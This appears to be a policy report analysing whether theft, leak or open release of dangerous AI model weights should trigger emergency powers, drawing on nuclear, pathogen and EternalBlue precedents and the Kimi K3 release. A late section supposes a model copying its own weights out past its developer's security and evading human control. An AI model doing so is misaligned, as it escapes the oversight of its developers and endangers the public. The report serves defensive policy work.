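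| Loss if a disaster happens | Expected loss | Net gain from the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 7 |
| 70 | 14 | 1 |
| 75 | 15 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | −5 |

A trigger that waits for damage could lose most of the gain, because attackers may strike before the most important repairs are finished. But the emergency programme should be compared with what the government could do under ordinary law. If ordinary measures cost 2 and would reduce the loss to 60, their net gain is 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6, only 1 less than the emergency programme's gain of 7. Emergency powers are more valuable where ordinary powers are slow or missing, such as for forcing DNA companies to screen orders, than for arresting a thief.

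The benefits of different measures also overlap. Suppose that removing the model from download sites and commercial services costs 3 and lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%. If a disaster would cause a loss of 100, this reduces the expected loss by 5 and is worth doing. Once defences have cut the possible loss to 40, it reduces the expected loss by only 2 and is not worth doing. A government should therefore not adopt every measure on the list merely because each would be worthwhile by itself.

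The government may never recover the weights, so it cannot wait for that before ending the emergency. It can instead set targets for the defences, such as repairing the worst flaws in power stations, and lift the emergency measures when it meets them.

For the hypothetical model Kestrel, the government would have from June to October to repair the power-station software that the March tests had shown to be vulnerable. It would already know which flaws to look for and who has to fix them, so emergency powers could still help a lot even though the weights had spread. Suppose instead that the tests had shown Kestrel could design a virus that no screening would recognise, and that no treatment would be ready for years. Emergency powers could then do little about the stolen copies, and the best remaining reason to use those powers would be to protect the developer's next model.

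## How do other fields respond to a dangerous loss before harm?

Nuclear companies, biological laboratories and intelligence agencies hold things that could do great harm in the wrong hands. When one goes missing, officials must decide how to respond before anyone has been hurt, as a government would after a theft of model weights. Judges have faced a similar decision when someone was about to publish dangerous information.

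### Nuclear material

In the United States, anyone licensed to hold a gram or more of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 must report a loss or theft to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of discovering it. The rule, *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also covers failed attempts at theft. A bomb needs kilograms of material, so licensees must report losses far too small to make one.

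The NRC used to set a one-hour limit for every physical security event. In 2023 the NRC replaced it with deadlines that depend on how serious the event is. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of physical security events* gives the details, and these are the main ones for a nuclear site:

| Deadline | What the company must report |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | An attack that is under way or imminent, or an official warning of one within 12 hours |
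| 1 hour | Reason to believe that someone has stolen material, tried to steal it or threatened to |
| 4 hours | An intruder in a protected area, or a newly discovered weakness that could defeat the site's defences |
| 8 hours | An uncorrected security fault that could let someone in undetected |

The shortest reporting deadline applies to an attack that guards may still be able to stop, rather than to a completed theft. This fits the argument from lost options, which is strongest just before the loss. A company can also retract a report that turns out to be wrong, so it has little reason to wait until it is certain.

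After a company reports a loss, the NRC may ask it to keep a telephone line open. The FBI can investigate, and the Department of Energy has teams that use radiation detectors to search for missing material. If a lost shipment turns up, the company must report that too.

Other countries share reports through a database run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of the incidents, or nearly 8%, were likely linked to trafficking or malicious use. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) counted three such cases among 147 incidents, but could not determine the intent behind another 21.

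Stolen nuclear material often stays missing, although searchers can find it in principle. Nuclear Engineering International reports that almost 55% of the thefts happened during transport, and that the material is still missing in more than 59% of those cases. That is roughly 240 cases. Most of the lost or stolen items in the database came from industry or medicine and could not fuel a bomb, so the authorities may have searched less hard for them.

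The comparison with model weights is weakest here. A piece of plutonium can be in only one place, so recovering it ends the danger, and a company can discover a loss by counting its stock. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer has to detect the copying itself, and recovering one copy may leave others.

### Dangerous pathogens

US regulators keep a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, including the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of a select agent must immediately notify federal regulators and the appropriate law enforcement agencies. The laboratory must report what is missing, how much, where it was kept and roughly when it went missing, and send in a form within seven days.

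The laboratory must report the loss even if it has since recovered the sample or identified the person responsible. This makes sense because someone who had a vial of bacteria or virus for a weekend could have grown more from it, so recovering the vial does not show that all of the pathogen has been recovered. Model weights can also be copied, which makes a pathogen a closer comparison for them than plutonium.

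Each laboratory must also prepare for a loss by writing a response plan and testing it with a drill at least once a year. Those with the most dangerous agents must also brief staff every year on how to recognise a colleague who may be a threat.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces these rules, received nine reports of losses and none of thefts from its 230 registered organisations and others that handle such agents. It passed all nine to the FBI. Eight were record-keeping problems, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory recovered the material. The programme also received 273 reports of releases, in which an agent escaped its containment or exposed a worker, but none made anyone ill.

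None of the year's nine losses was the kind of event the rule is meant to catch. These false alarms are acceptable because each one requires only some telephone calls and a few days of an investigator's time. If every report closed the laboratory for a month, regulators would need much better evidence before acting, and laboratories would have a strong reason not to report.

Reporting duties also depend on somebody noticing the loss. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist in charge of the flask the spores came from, but he died before any trial. The first sign of a loss was people falling ill. An insider with permission to handle a pathogen can take a tiny amount and grow more elsewhere, much as an employee could copy weights.

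However, copying a file takes none of the skill or equipment needed to grow a pathogen, and every copy is perfect, while a culture can die. Regulators have also already decided which pathogens are dangerous, so a laboratory that loses one only has to check the list. A developer might lose a new model before anyone has tested what it can do.

### Stolen hacking tools

The closest case of acting on a loss before it causes harm is the theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The tools were computer files, so the thieves could copy them and nobody could get the copies back. One tool, called EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a 2017 Washington Post story published in the Daily Herald, reports that the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years. Some officials had discussed whether the flaw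 was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes a first set of tools |
| January 2017 | The group lists other tools it has |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues a repair for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits |
| 14 April 2017 | The group publishes EternalBlue and other tools for attacking Windows |
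| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins |
| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins |

#### Did the agency warn Microsoft?

The NSA probably did warn Microsoft. A former senior official told the Post that after the leak in August 2016, the Obama administration decided that the NSA should alert the affected companies. The Post reported that the agency eventually told Microsoft about EternalBlue, which allowed the company to prepare the March patch. The NSA did not respond to the paper's requests for comment.

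Microsoft's statements are harder to interpret. Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017) reported that, on the day of the April leak, the company said nobody except reporters had contacted it "in relation to the materials released by Shadow Brokers". But the NSA could have told Microsoft about the flaw earlier without mentioning the group. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) noted that Microsoft usually credits whoever reports a flaw but named nobody for this one. It added that the list from January had given the NSA reason to expect a leak.

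Microsoft released the repair a month before the public leak, whoever prompted it. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) reports that nine of the 12 leaked tools relied on flaws the company had already fixed, in one case as early as 2008, and that the other three did not work on any version of Windows it still supported. The next day, the US government told users to update, in CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017).

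#### Why damage still followed

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Its makers combined EternalBlue with code that let it spread between computers by itself. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) compared the theft of EternalBlue to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. If anything, this understates the problem, because stolen code, unlike a missile, can be used more than once.

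The repair protected only those who installed it. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the digital agency of England's National Health Service (NHS) sent critical alerts in March and April telling hospitals to update their computers, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so, and the agency could not force them to. The agency had inspected the cybersecurity of 88 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and none had passed.

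WannaCry disrupted at least 80 trusts, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Every infected NHS organisation was running either Windows without the update or a version of Windows too old for normal support. Most infected devices ran a supported version, so their owners could have installed the update. The health department had a plan for such an attack but had never rehearsed it locally, and at first it was unclear who was in charge. The attack slowed that evening mainly because a researcher activated a "kill switch" in the malicious code.

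NotPetya came more than six weeks later and also used EternalBlue, but it could collect passwords from one computer and use them to enter others, including some that had been patched. The White House blamed the Russian military for the attack and called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", with billions of dollars in damage. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, and about 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

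Acting early still helped, because without the March repair, every supported Windows computer with the flaw would have been open to attack when EternalBlue became public, and Microsoft would have had 28 days before WannaCry to write, test and distribute a fix. According to the Post, US systems mostly escaped WannaCry, and the US military and many other institutions had updated especially vulnerable software during the years the NSA used EternalBlue.

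#### Would an emergency declaration have helped?

Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that the missing step was a senior official telling the world how serious the flaw was. The White House held an emergency meeting of Cabinet-level officials only after WannaCry. Declaring an emergency in April might have publicised the danger, and the government might have been able to use emergency powers to force some organisations to update or disconnect their computers.

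Before the leak, one reason for discretion was that a loud warning would have shown attackers which patch to study. That reason largely disappeared on 14 April, when the finished tool became available for anyone to download. The next four weeks are therefore the best example here of a period when a government could have gained something by treating spread itself as an emergency. However, much of the harm happened outside the United States, and an American declaration would not have bound hospitals in England or companies in Ukraine.

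The EternalBlue precedent is probably too encouraging for model weights. Defenders knew which flaw to fix, one company could fix it, and the repair was ready before the public leak. No single repair would stop a stolen model that finds new flaws, and there may be no repair at all for one that helps with biological weapons. However, a model needs expensive hardware, which EternalBlue did not, so fewer people could use it at once.

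### Plans for printing guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for making a plastic pistol with a 3D printer. Within days the US State Department told it to take them down, saying that putting them online amounted to exporting weapons data without a licence. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies remained on other sites.

The company sued, arguing that the government was violating its freedom of speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let it publish while the case continued. The court reasoned that the company could still publish later if it was wrongly stopped now, whereas files wrongly published would stay online for good. It applied this argument from lost options without requiring proof that anyone had been shot. One of the three judges dissented because she thought the majority had neglected the free-speech question.

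In 2018 the federal government agreed in a settlement to allow publication from 1 August. Several states sued to stop it, and on 31 July Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the release. When he extended the order in August, he found that the states were likely to suffer irreparable harm, partly because such guns are hard to trace and metal detectors may miss them.

Lasnik thought a new release could still do harm even though the files had been online since 2013, because finding a file on an obscure site is harder than downloading it from the company's own website. His point is reasonable for guns, because each additional person who has one adds risk.

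The order did not keep the designs from people who wanted them. Defense Distributed soon offered to sell them directly to American customers, and in 2020 other designers published plans for a much more capable gun. The objection to Lasnik's argument is even stronger for a dangerous AI model, if one surviving copy is enough to cause a disaster.

### The hydrogen bomb article

An earlier case began in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from unclassified sources and interviews. The government argued that the information was secret by law wherever he had found it, and that March Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, blocked the article before it was printed.

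Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, after which the right to publish would be worth nothing. Wrongly blocking it would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people would be alive to correct the mistake.

The order lasted less than six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who followed the case, wrote a letter containing much of the same information, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

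The catch-up gap, as the term is used for AI models, turned out to be about half a year. The attempt to suppress the article may have shortened it, because the case was what got Hansen interested. A government that declares an emergency over a model similarly risks drawing attention to what the model can do, and should probably say more about the repairs people need to make than about the capability.

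Nobody seems to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article, but that is weak evidence that publishing model weights would be harmless. A country that understands the design still needs scarce nuclear material, an atomic bomb to set off the fusion, and a large engineering programme. The article described how a weapon works, whereas model weights are more like EternalBlue, which a novice could use without understanding the flaw it exploits.

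### Why a loss rarely becomes a national emergency

A loss alone is commonly enough to require a report and start an investigation or a repair, and courts have sometimes stopped a publication because it might lead to a serious loss. The president did not declare a national emergency specifically because of any of these losses.

President Bill Clinton declared a national emergency in November 1994 over the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and his successors kept renewing it. Barack Obama declared another in April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. Both mainly support sanctions against foreigners, and both concern a continuing threat rather than a single theft. Obama's declaration was already in force when the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. It allowed the government to freeze the property of certain hackers, but not to require organizations such as hospitals to update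 Windows.

The number of false alarms partly explains why governments reserve emergencies for broader threats. If a president had declared an emergency for each select agent reported missing in 2024, there would have been nine, mostly over clerical errors. Reporting a loss within an hour takes little enough effort that governments can require it every time. The same would be true for model weights, regardless of what AI developers must report today.

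The confirmed theft of a dangerous model could still justify a stronger response than a missing vial does. There may be only a handful of such models at any time, so false alarms should be rarer. The loss of one would also be closer to the theft of a finished weapon than to the loss of a gram of plutonium. The Shadow Brokers case suggests that a government should first make sure its response includes the power to get repairs installed.

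## Should theft, accidental leak and open release count alike?

Model weights can get out through theft or carelessness, as dangerous material does from nuclear companies and laboratories. They can also be published deliberately, as Defense Distributed and *The Progressive* meant to do with what they had, arguing in court that they were entitled to. Every route puts the same file on someone else's computer, which is a reason to treat them alike, but they differ in how much warning a government gets, whom it has to deal with afterwards and whether the public benefits.

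### How the routes differ

| | Theft | Accidental leak | Open release | Self-copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the weights | Often a single state or group | A few people at first, perhaps everyone later | Anyone who wants them | Nobody in particular; the model runs on computers it has rented or broken into |
| Who knows | Perhaps only the thief | Whoever finds the file, and sometimes the developer | Everyone | Perhaps nobody |
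| Warning | Intelligence reports, if any | Usually none | Days or weeks, if the developer announces a date | Perhaps earlier attempts during tests |
| Is it lawful? | No | The leak may break a contract; reposting the file may break the law | Generally yes | Unclear, since no person made the copy |
| Public benefits | None | Small | Often large | None |

A secret theft and an open release are nearly opposites. After an open release, the government knows which model got out and when, but it doesn't know who has it and can't bargain with every holder. After a secret theft, the government may know nothing for months, but if it does find out, there may be only one holder, with its own reasons to keep the weights private.

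An accidental leak can start with a few people holding copies and end with the weights publicly available. Meta had sent LLaMA only to approved researchers, but a week after the announcement anyone could download it. The person responsible for a leak may also hesitate to report it during the hours when the authorities could still reach everyone with a copy.

### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Open release is the hardest route to classify. The best-documented recent case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026 with a promise to publish the weights on 27 July. Until then, people could use the model only through a hosted service.

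The next day David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, cited K3 as a reason not to require federal approval of models before release, arguing that other countries would not follow American rules. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed giving the government a standing power to block leading models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, which reported both positions, pointed out that US regulators could not directly control a Chinese company's release.

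#### What Washington considered

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four measures that officials had considered the year before:

- putting several Chinese AI companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence;
- issuing a security warning to discourage American companies from using Chinese models;
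- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using powers meant to protect domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped all four. By the time K3 revived the idea of a ban, some of those officials had left.

Within days, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The Commerce Department was also formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. An official told Schwartz that talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were only preliminary (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to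 Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

Most of this concerned who had built K3 and how, rather than what a stranger could do with the weights. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models in general. The four measures would mainly have stopped or discouraged Americans from using K3 after its release, and none would have stopped Moonshot from publishing it.

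#### The test of 23 July

The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the release date. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. The most serious result is the ability to run any code on the target. The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2.

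| | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws it turned into full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was better at cyberattacks than any model the public could already download. It scored 32% on ExploitBench against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had reached only step 11 of the network attack on average. The institutes concluded from the one complete attack that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such attacks.

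The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder. On the other hand, the assessment was preliminary and narrow. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and their overall rating of its hacking skill came from ExploitBench alone. The institutes did not assess whether K3 could help make biological weapons, which matters at least as much for a proliferation trigger.

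#### The industry letter and the release

On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), opposing restrictions. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia but not Anthropic. Willison notes in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that OpenAI signed late.

The signers concede that once a developer releases weights, it can no longer control them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed models can also fail or be broken into. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would amount to a damage trigger if the phrase means harm that has already happened.

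Many of the signers have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that chip makers like Nvidia gain from every additional model that people run, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their income by selling access to models nobody else has. Either side may still be right, but these financial interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

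Moonshot published the weights on schedule, together with tools for running the model efficiently. Developers anywhere could then use, copy, modify and distribute it, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Under the licence, however, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must first make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

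#### What the US government finally did

The government did nothing that affected K3's release. In early August the White House finished a framework that lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for review before launch. The framework is not public, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Policy on Chinese models remained unsettled.

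The most concrete step was a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, almost four months after the release. It requires a licence before Chinese companies can access large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule could therefore delay K3's successors, but it doesn't affect K3 itself, which has already been released.

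### Were the eleven days usable?

Washington had almost no chance to stop the release. The government can act very fast against an American developer, as its June order to Anthropic showed. It had no comparable power over a company in Beijing, and after the test results it had only four days to use whatever influence it had.

The Entity List would have been a weak threat. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) was already on it and still published GLM-5.2 in June. Threatening to restrict access to American customers might have worked better, since K3's licence suggests that Moonshot hopes to earn money from large companies that host the model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making market access for every model, Chinese or American, conditional on tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Such a rule gives developers a reason to wait for the tests,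 but it has to exist before the announcement, because nobody could write and enforce one in eleven days.

Beijing could have stopped the release of K3. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the government has this power, and infers that officials did not consider K3 an unacceptable risk. The July test results made that view defensible. If Washington had asked Beijing to block the release, it would also have been asking for a favour in the same week that it accused Moonshot of theft and threatened sanctions.

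The notice was more useful for preparation. Eleven days is long enough to install the most urgent software fixes, warn operators of power stations and hospitals, and ask American cloud companies what they would do if a serious problem emerged. But attackers could already use K3 through Moonshot's service from 16 July, and its safeguards did not stop them from developing exploits. On 27 July, Moonshot lost the ability to monitor those users, improve the safeguards or cut anyone off.

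K3's hacking ability would probably not have justified declaring an emergency. The model was well behind the best closed models, and attackers already had access to an open model that was only somewhat worse. Such releases are also frequent enough that a government treating each one as an emergency would have to declare one every few weeks.

Advance notice of an open release is voluntary. If governments regularly used the days before a release to block it, developers abroad could announce a model and publish its weights in the same hour. A trigger that covers imminent open release therefore works best on developers that the government can require to give notice.

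### Limits that Moonshot and China have set themselves

Moonshot again gave eleven days' notice for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announcing it on 24 October and releasing it on 4 November. This time it had first cut some of the model's hacking ability. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

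This is a real commitment from a company that had not disclosed any such cuts for K3, but it permits a great deal, because an open model does not extend the frontier as long as some other model is better at hacking. The better model may be a hosted one whose developer checks requests and bans abusers, which nobody can do for the open model. Moonshot also decides where the frontier is.

K3.1 Pro, for example, was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests on simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. Anthropic had stronger models than Mythos 5 by then, so K3.1 Pro did not extend the frontier, and Moonshot kept its word. But anyone could now download a level of hacking skill that had been available only from closed models.

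AISI published that result more than a month after the weights came out, so the government evidence was too late to inform a decision about the release, even though K3.1 Pro was a much more plausible candidate for emergency action than K3. Eleven days' notice has limited value unless testers have access to the model well before the announcement.

China's government may also be moving towards limits. In mid-October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restricting exports of tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. The draft, still open for comment when Moonshot made its announcement, cites the danger to critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. Its effect would depend largely on how officials treat general models. K3.1 Pro can find vulnerabilities, but most people use it for ordinary programming, so a rule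 aimed at specialised hacking tools might not cover it.

Webster doubts that AI models' hacking skill alone will make Beijing stop open releases. China was already vulnerable to American spies and saboteurs, so a better open model changes how it is vulnerable more than how much. He also suggests that officials may feel they have time. If Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, unexpected dangers should appear in the American models first, and Beijing could then block the next release. That reasoning is sensible as long as the danger becomes publicly known within six months.

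### The case for leaving open release out

Opponents of including open release argue that it should be treated differently from theft because it does a lot of good. Their best example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after hosted models refused to do so. Hugging Face said, however, that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Open release also helps research. AISI notes that some kinds of safety research require the weights, including work by one of its own teams, and that a provider cannot alter or withdraw an open model that others depend on. Open models also cost less to run. AISI's long network attack cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. At the lowest of those prices, a hospital's security team could afford to test its own network every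 day, and a criminal could afford to attack it just as often.

One argument against restrictions is that they mostly move users to competitors. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that GLM-5.2 came out a day after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, and that Z.ai's founder used the occasion to lament sudden restrictions on leading models. It also argues that restricting one model does not stop others from gaining the same capability. Within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, two security companies got comparable results on the same software by combining older open models.

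That last point is weaker than it looks. By then everyone knew that the software contained serious flaws, which made them easier to find. In July the best closed models still achieved full code execution on 20 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while K3 achieved it on none, so keeping the strongest models closed had withheld some capability from the public, at least for a while.

In the United States, a ban on publication would also have to comply with the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read an idea from trillions of numbers, though researchers do publish them so that others can check and extend their work. Moonshot, which is in China, probably has no First Amendment rights, because the Supreme Court held in 2020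 that foreign organisations operating abroad have none. But Moonshot's American users might object that a ban violates their own rights, because the Court decided in 1965 that Americans may receive political publications from abroad without having to request them from the government.

A thief has none of these arguments. Nobody needs a stolen copy for research, and the law already forbids taking it.

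### Why intent should not decide what counts

The argument for counting all three alike is that a copy of the weights works the same way however its holder got it. If a model can design a dangerous virus for a thief, it can also do so for someone who downloaded it under a permissive licence. Open release can even be the worst of the three, because it immediately makes the model available to everyone a thief might have sold it to.

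Excluding open release would also create a loophole. Suppose a foreign state steals the weights of a dangerous model and then posts them under an open licence. A rule about theft would cover the theft but not the posting, which removes any chance of containment. A developer whose weights had partly leaked could also publish the rest and describe the whole event as a release.

The benefits still matter, but they affect how much evidence the government should want before it acts. Under the earlier rule, preventing an irreversible step is worthwhile when *pL* > *B* + *c*, where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* is the loss if it is, *B* is the benefit given up and *c* is the unrecoverable cost of the measures. The table applies this rule with invented numbers and assumes that a single state would do less harm with the model than the whole public would.

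| What the government prevents | *L* | *B* | *c* | Worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release, with no other access | 100 | 10 | 2 | 12% |
| Open release, with the model hosted instead | 100 | 3 | 2 | 5% |
| Theft by one state | 30 | 0 | 2 | about 7% |

If blocking a release means that nobody gets the model, the government needs stronger evidence to block it than to prevent a theft. If the developer can host the model in the meantime, the public loses much less, and in this example the government needs weaker evidence than for theft. The result depends on the numbers, but there is no general reason to think that open release always deserves more tolerance than theft.

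As before, *L* covers only the harm that the release or theft adds. For K3 that was probably small, because GLM-5.2 was already public.

Theft, accidental leak and open release should therefore all count if the model has a dangerous capability that people cannot already download, but the measures should depend on the route. The government can use police and intelligence agencies against a thief. If a domestic developer plans a release, the government should give it a hearing, keep any delay short and reviewable, and let it keep hosting the model if that is safe. If the developer is foreign, the government's realistic choices are to negotiate with the developer's government and to prepare defences at home.

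### Copying a model through its answers

The definition of proliferation used so far leaves out distillation, because the weights stay where they are. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and CISA called Chinese companies' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" in their September 2026 advisory. An American official might reasonably ask why stealing the weights should be an emergency when someone can get much of their value by querying the model.

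Developers routinely distill large models, using them to train smaller, cheaper ones. By July the Trump administration was distinguishing this from covert, industrial-scale distillation, which companies carry out through fraudulent accounts or by evading access limits, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The signers of the industry letter make a similar distinction and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful distillation.

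Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and has no obvious reason to flatter a rival, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance, and Uren cites Lambert as another sceptic. However, one of Reuters' sources said that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from Z.ai, which had been planned for November. If so, distillation was important to at least one company.

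That delay also distinguishes distillation from theft. A developer can interrupt distillation by closing accounts, limiting suspicious requests or changing what the model reveals in its answers. The copying happens over millions of exchanges, so control isn't lost on any particular day. It produces a different model whose abilities are unknown until someone tests it, whereas a stolen file has all the original's abilities from the start.

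For those reasons, distillation should not count as proliferation. It is a continuing problem that developers can reduce, so ordinary tools such as sanctions, lawsuits and better account checks suit it. If the imitator's model turns out to have a dangerous capability, the theft or release of that model's weights should count like any other. This leaves a gap, because the imitator could use the model privately without meeting the trigger. But distillation is so common that counting it would put the government in a permanent state of emergency.

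### A model that copies itself out

A model copying itself should count, because it puts a working copy of the weights beyond the developer's control. This may be worse than theft in one respect, since the copy might already be running with nobody in charge of it. After a theft, someone still has to decide to use the model, and a government can threaten or bargain with the thief.

The model would still need a powerful server, probably a rented one, so a government's first hours would be better spent contacting cloud companies than looking for a culprit.

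If a model copies its own weights, that may also be evidence that it is dangerous. The revoked 2023 executive order counted the ability to evade human control through deception as a dangerous capability, and a model that defeated its developer's security to get its weights out would come close to proving it had that ability. But if an engineer gives a model access to the weights and asks it to back up a project, it might send them to an outside server without evading anyone. Before treating the copy as proof of danger, investigators would need to know whether there were any controls and, if so, how the model got past them.

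If the developer blocks a model's attempt to copy its own weights out, no copy gets outside the developer's servers. The weights may still be about to spread, because the model could try again, and other copies on those servers would have the same tendencies. As far as anyone knows, the July attack by OpenAI's models let no weights out, so it belongs under the capability or damage trigger.

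## How would a government learn of the spread, and do current rules count it as an incident?

An open release of model weights is public, but a theft may go unnoticed because the developer still has its copy and the thief has good reason to keep quiet. For thefts, a proliferation trigger therefore depends on someone noticing the copying and reporting it to the government.

### How a theft might come to light

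The best chance of detecting a theft is an alarm on the developer's network when a very large transfer leaves it. But a thief could take a month to copy out a model the size of Kimi K3, sending about 50 gigabytes a day. This would use less than 1% of a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a company whose staff often move large datasets might miss it.

Employees may be able to take weights without using the network. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still stored on researchers' own machines. She also mentioned an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, which many people consider a leader in security. According to US prosecutors, he copied files for about a year, and Google noticed only when he uploaded more files seven months later. Documents are easier to hide than weights because they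 are much smaller, but a developer's staff can take files for a long time before anyone notices.

Alarms can also be false. As an invented example, suppose that someone tries to steal the weights in 2% of months. The alarm goes off in 80% of those months, and by mistake in 5% of the others. When it goes off, the chance of a real theft is:

0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049) ≈ 25%

In the earlier example, justifying a lockdown required a warning that was more than 12% likely to be right if tests had already shown the model to be dangerous, or more than 60% likely if the model was untested and had a 20% chance of being dangerous. This alarm would justify a lockdown only for the tested model.

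People may also discover a theft or leak when they come across the copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it. Similar answers are weaker evidence today, because a company could have produced them by distillation. Comparing the weights would provide much stronger evidence, but if a thief runs the model in private, investigators have neither answers nor weights to compare.

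An intelligence agency will sometimes learn of a theft before the developer does, for example from an informant in the country that stole the model. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants US agencies to collect intelligence specifically on threats to AI systems and issue emergency reports about them. He also wants key company staff to get security clearances faster. If those staff lack clearances, an agency might know about a planned theft and be unable to tell the people who could stop it.

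### RAND's five security levels

The chance of a theft depends partly on which attackers a developer can keep out. In RAND's 2024 study of model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest kind of attack that the defences at each level should be able to stop.

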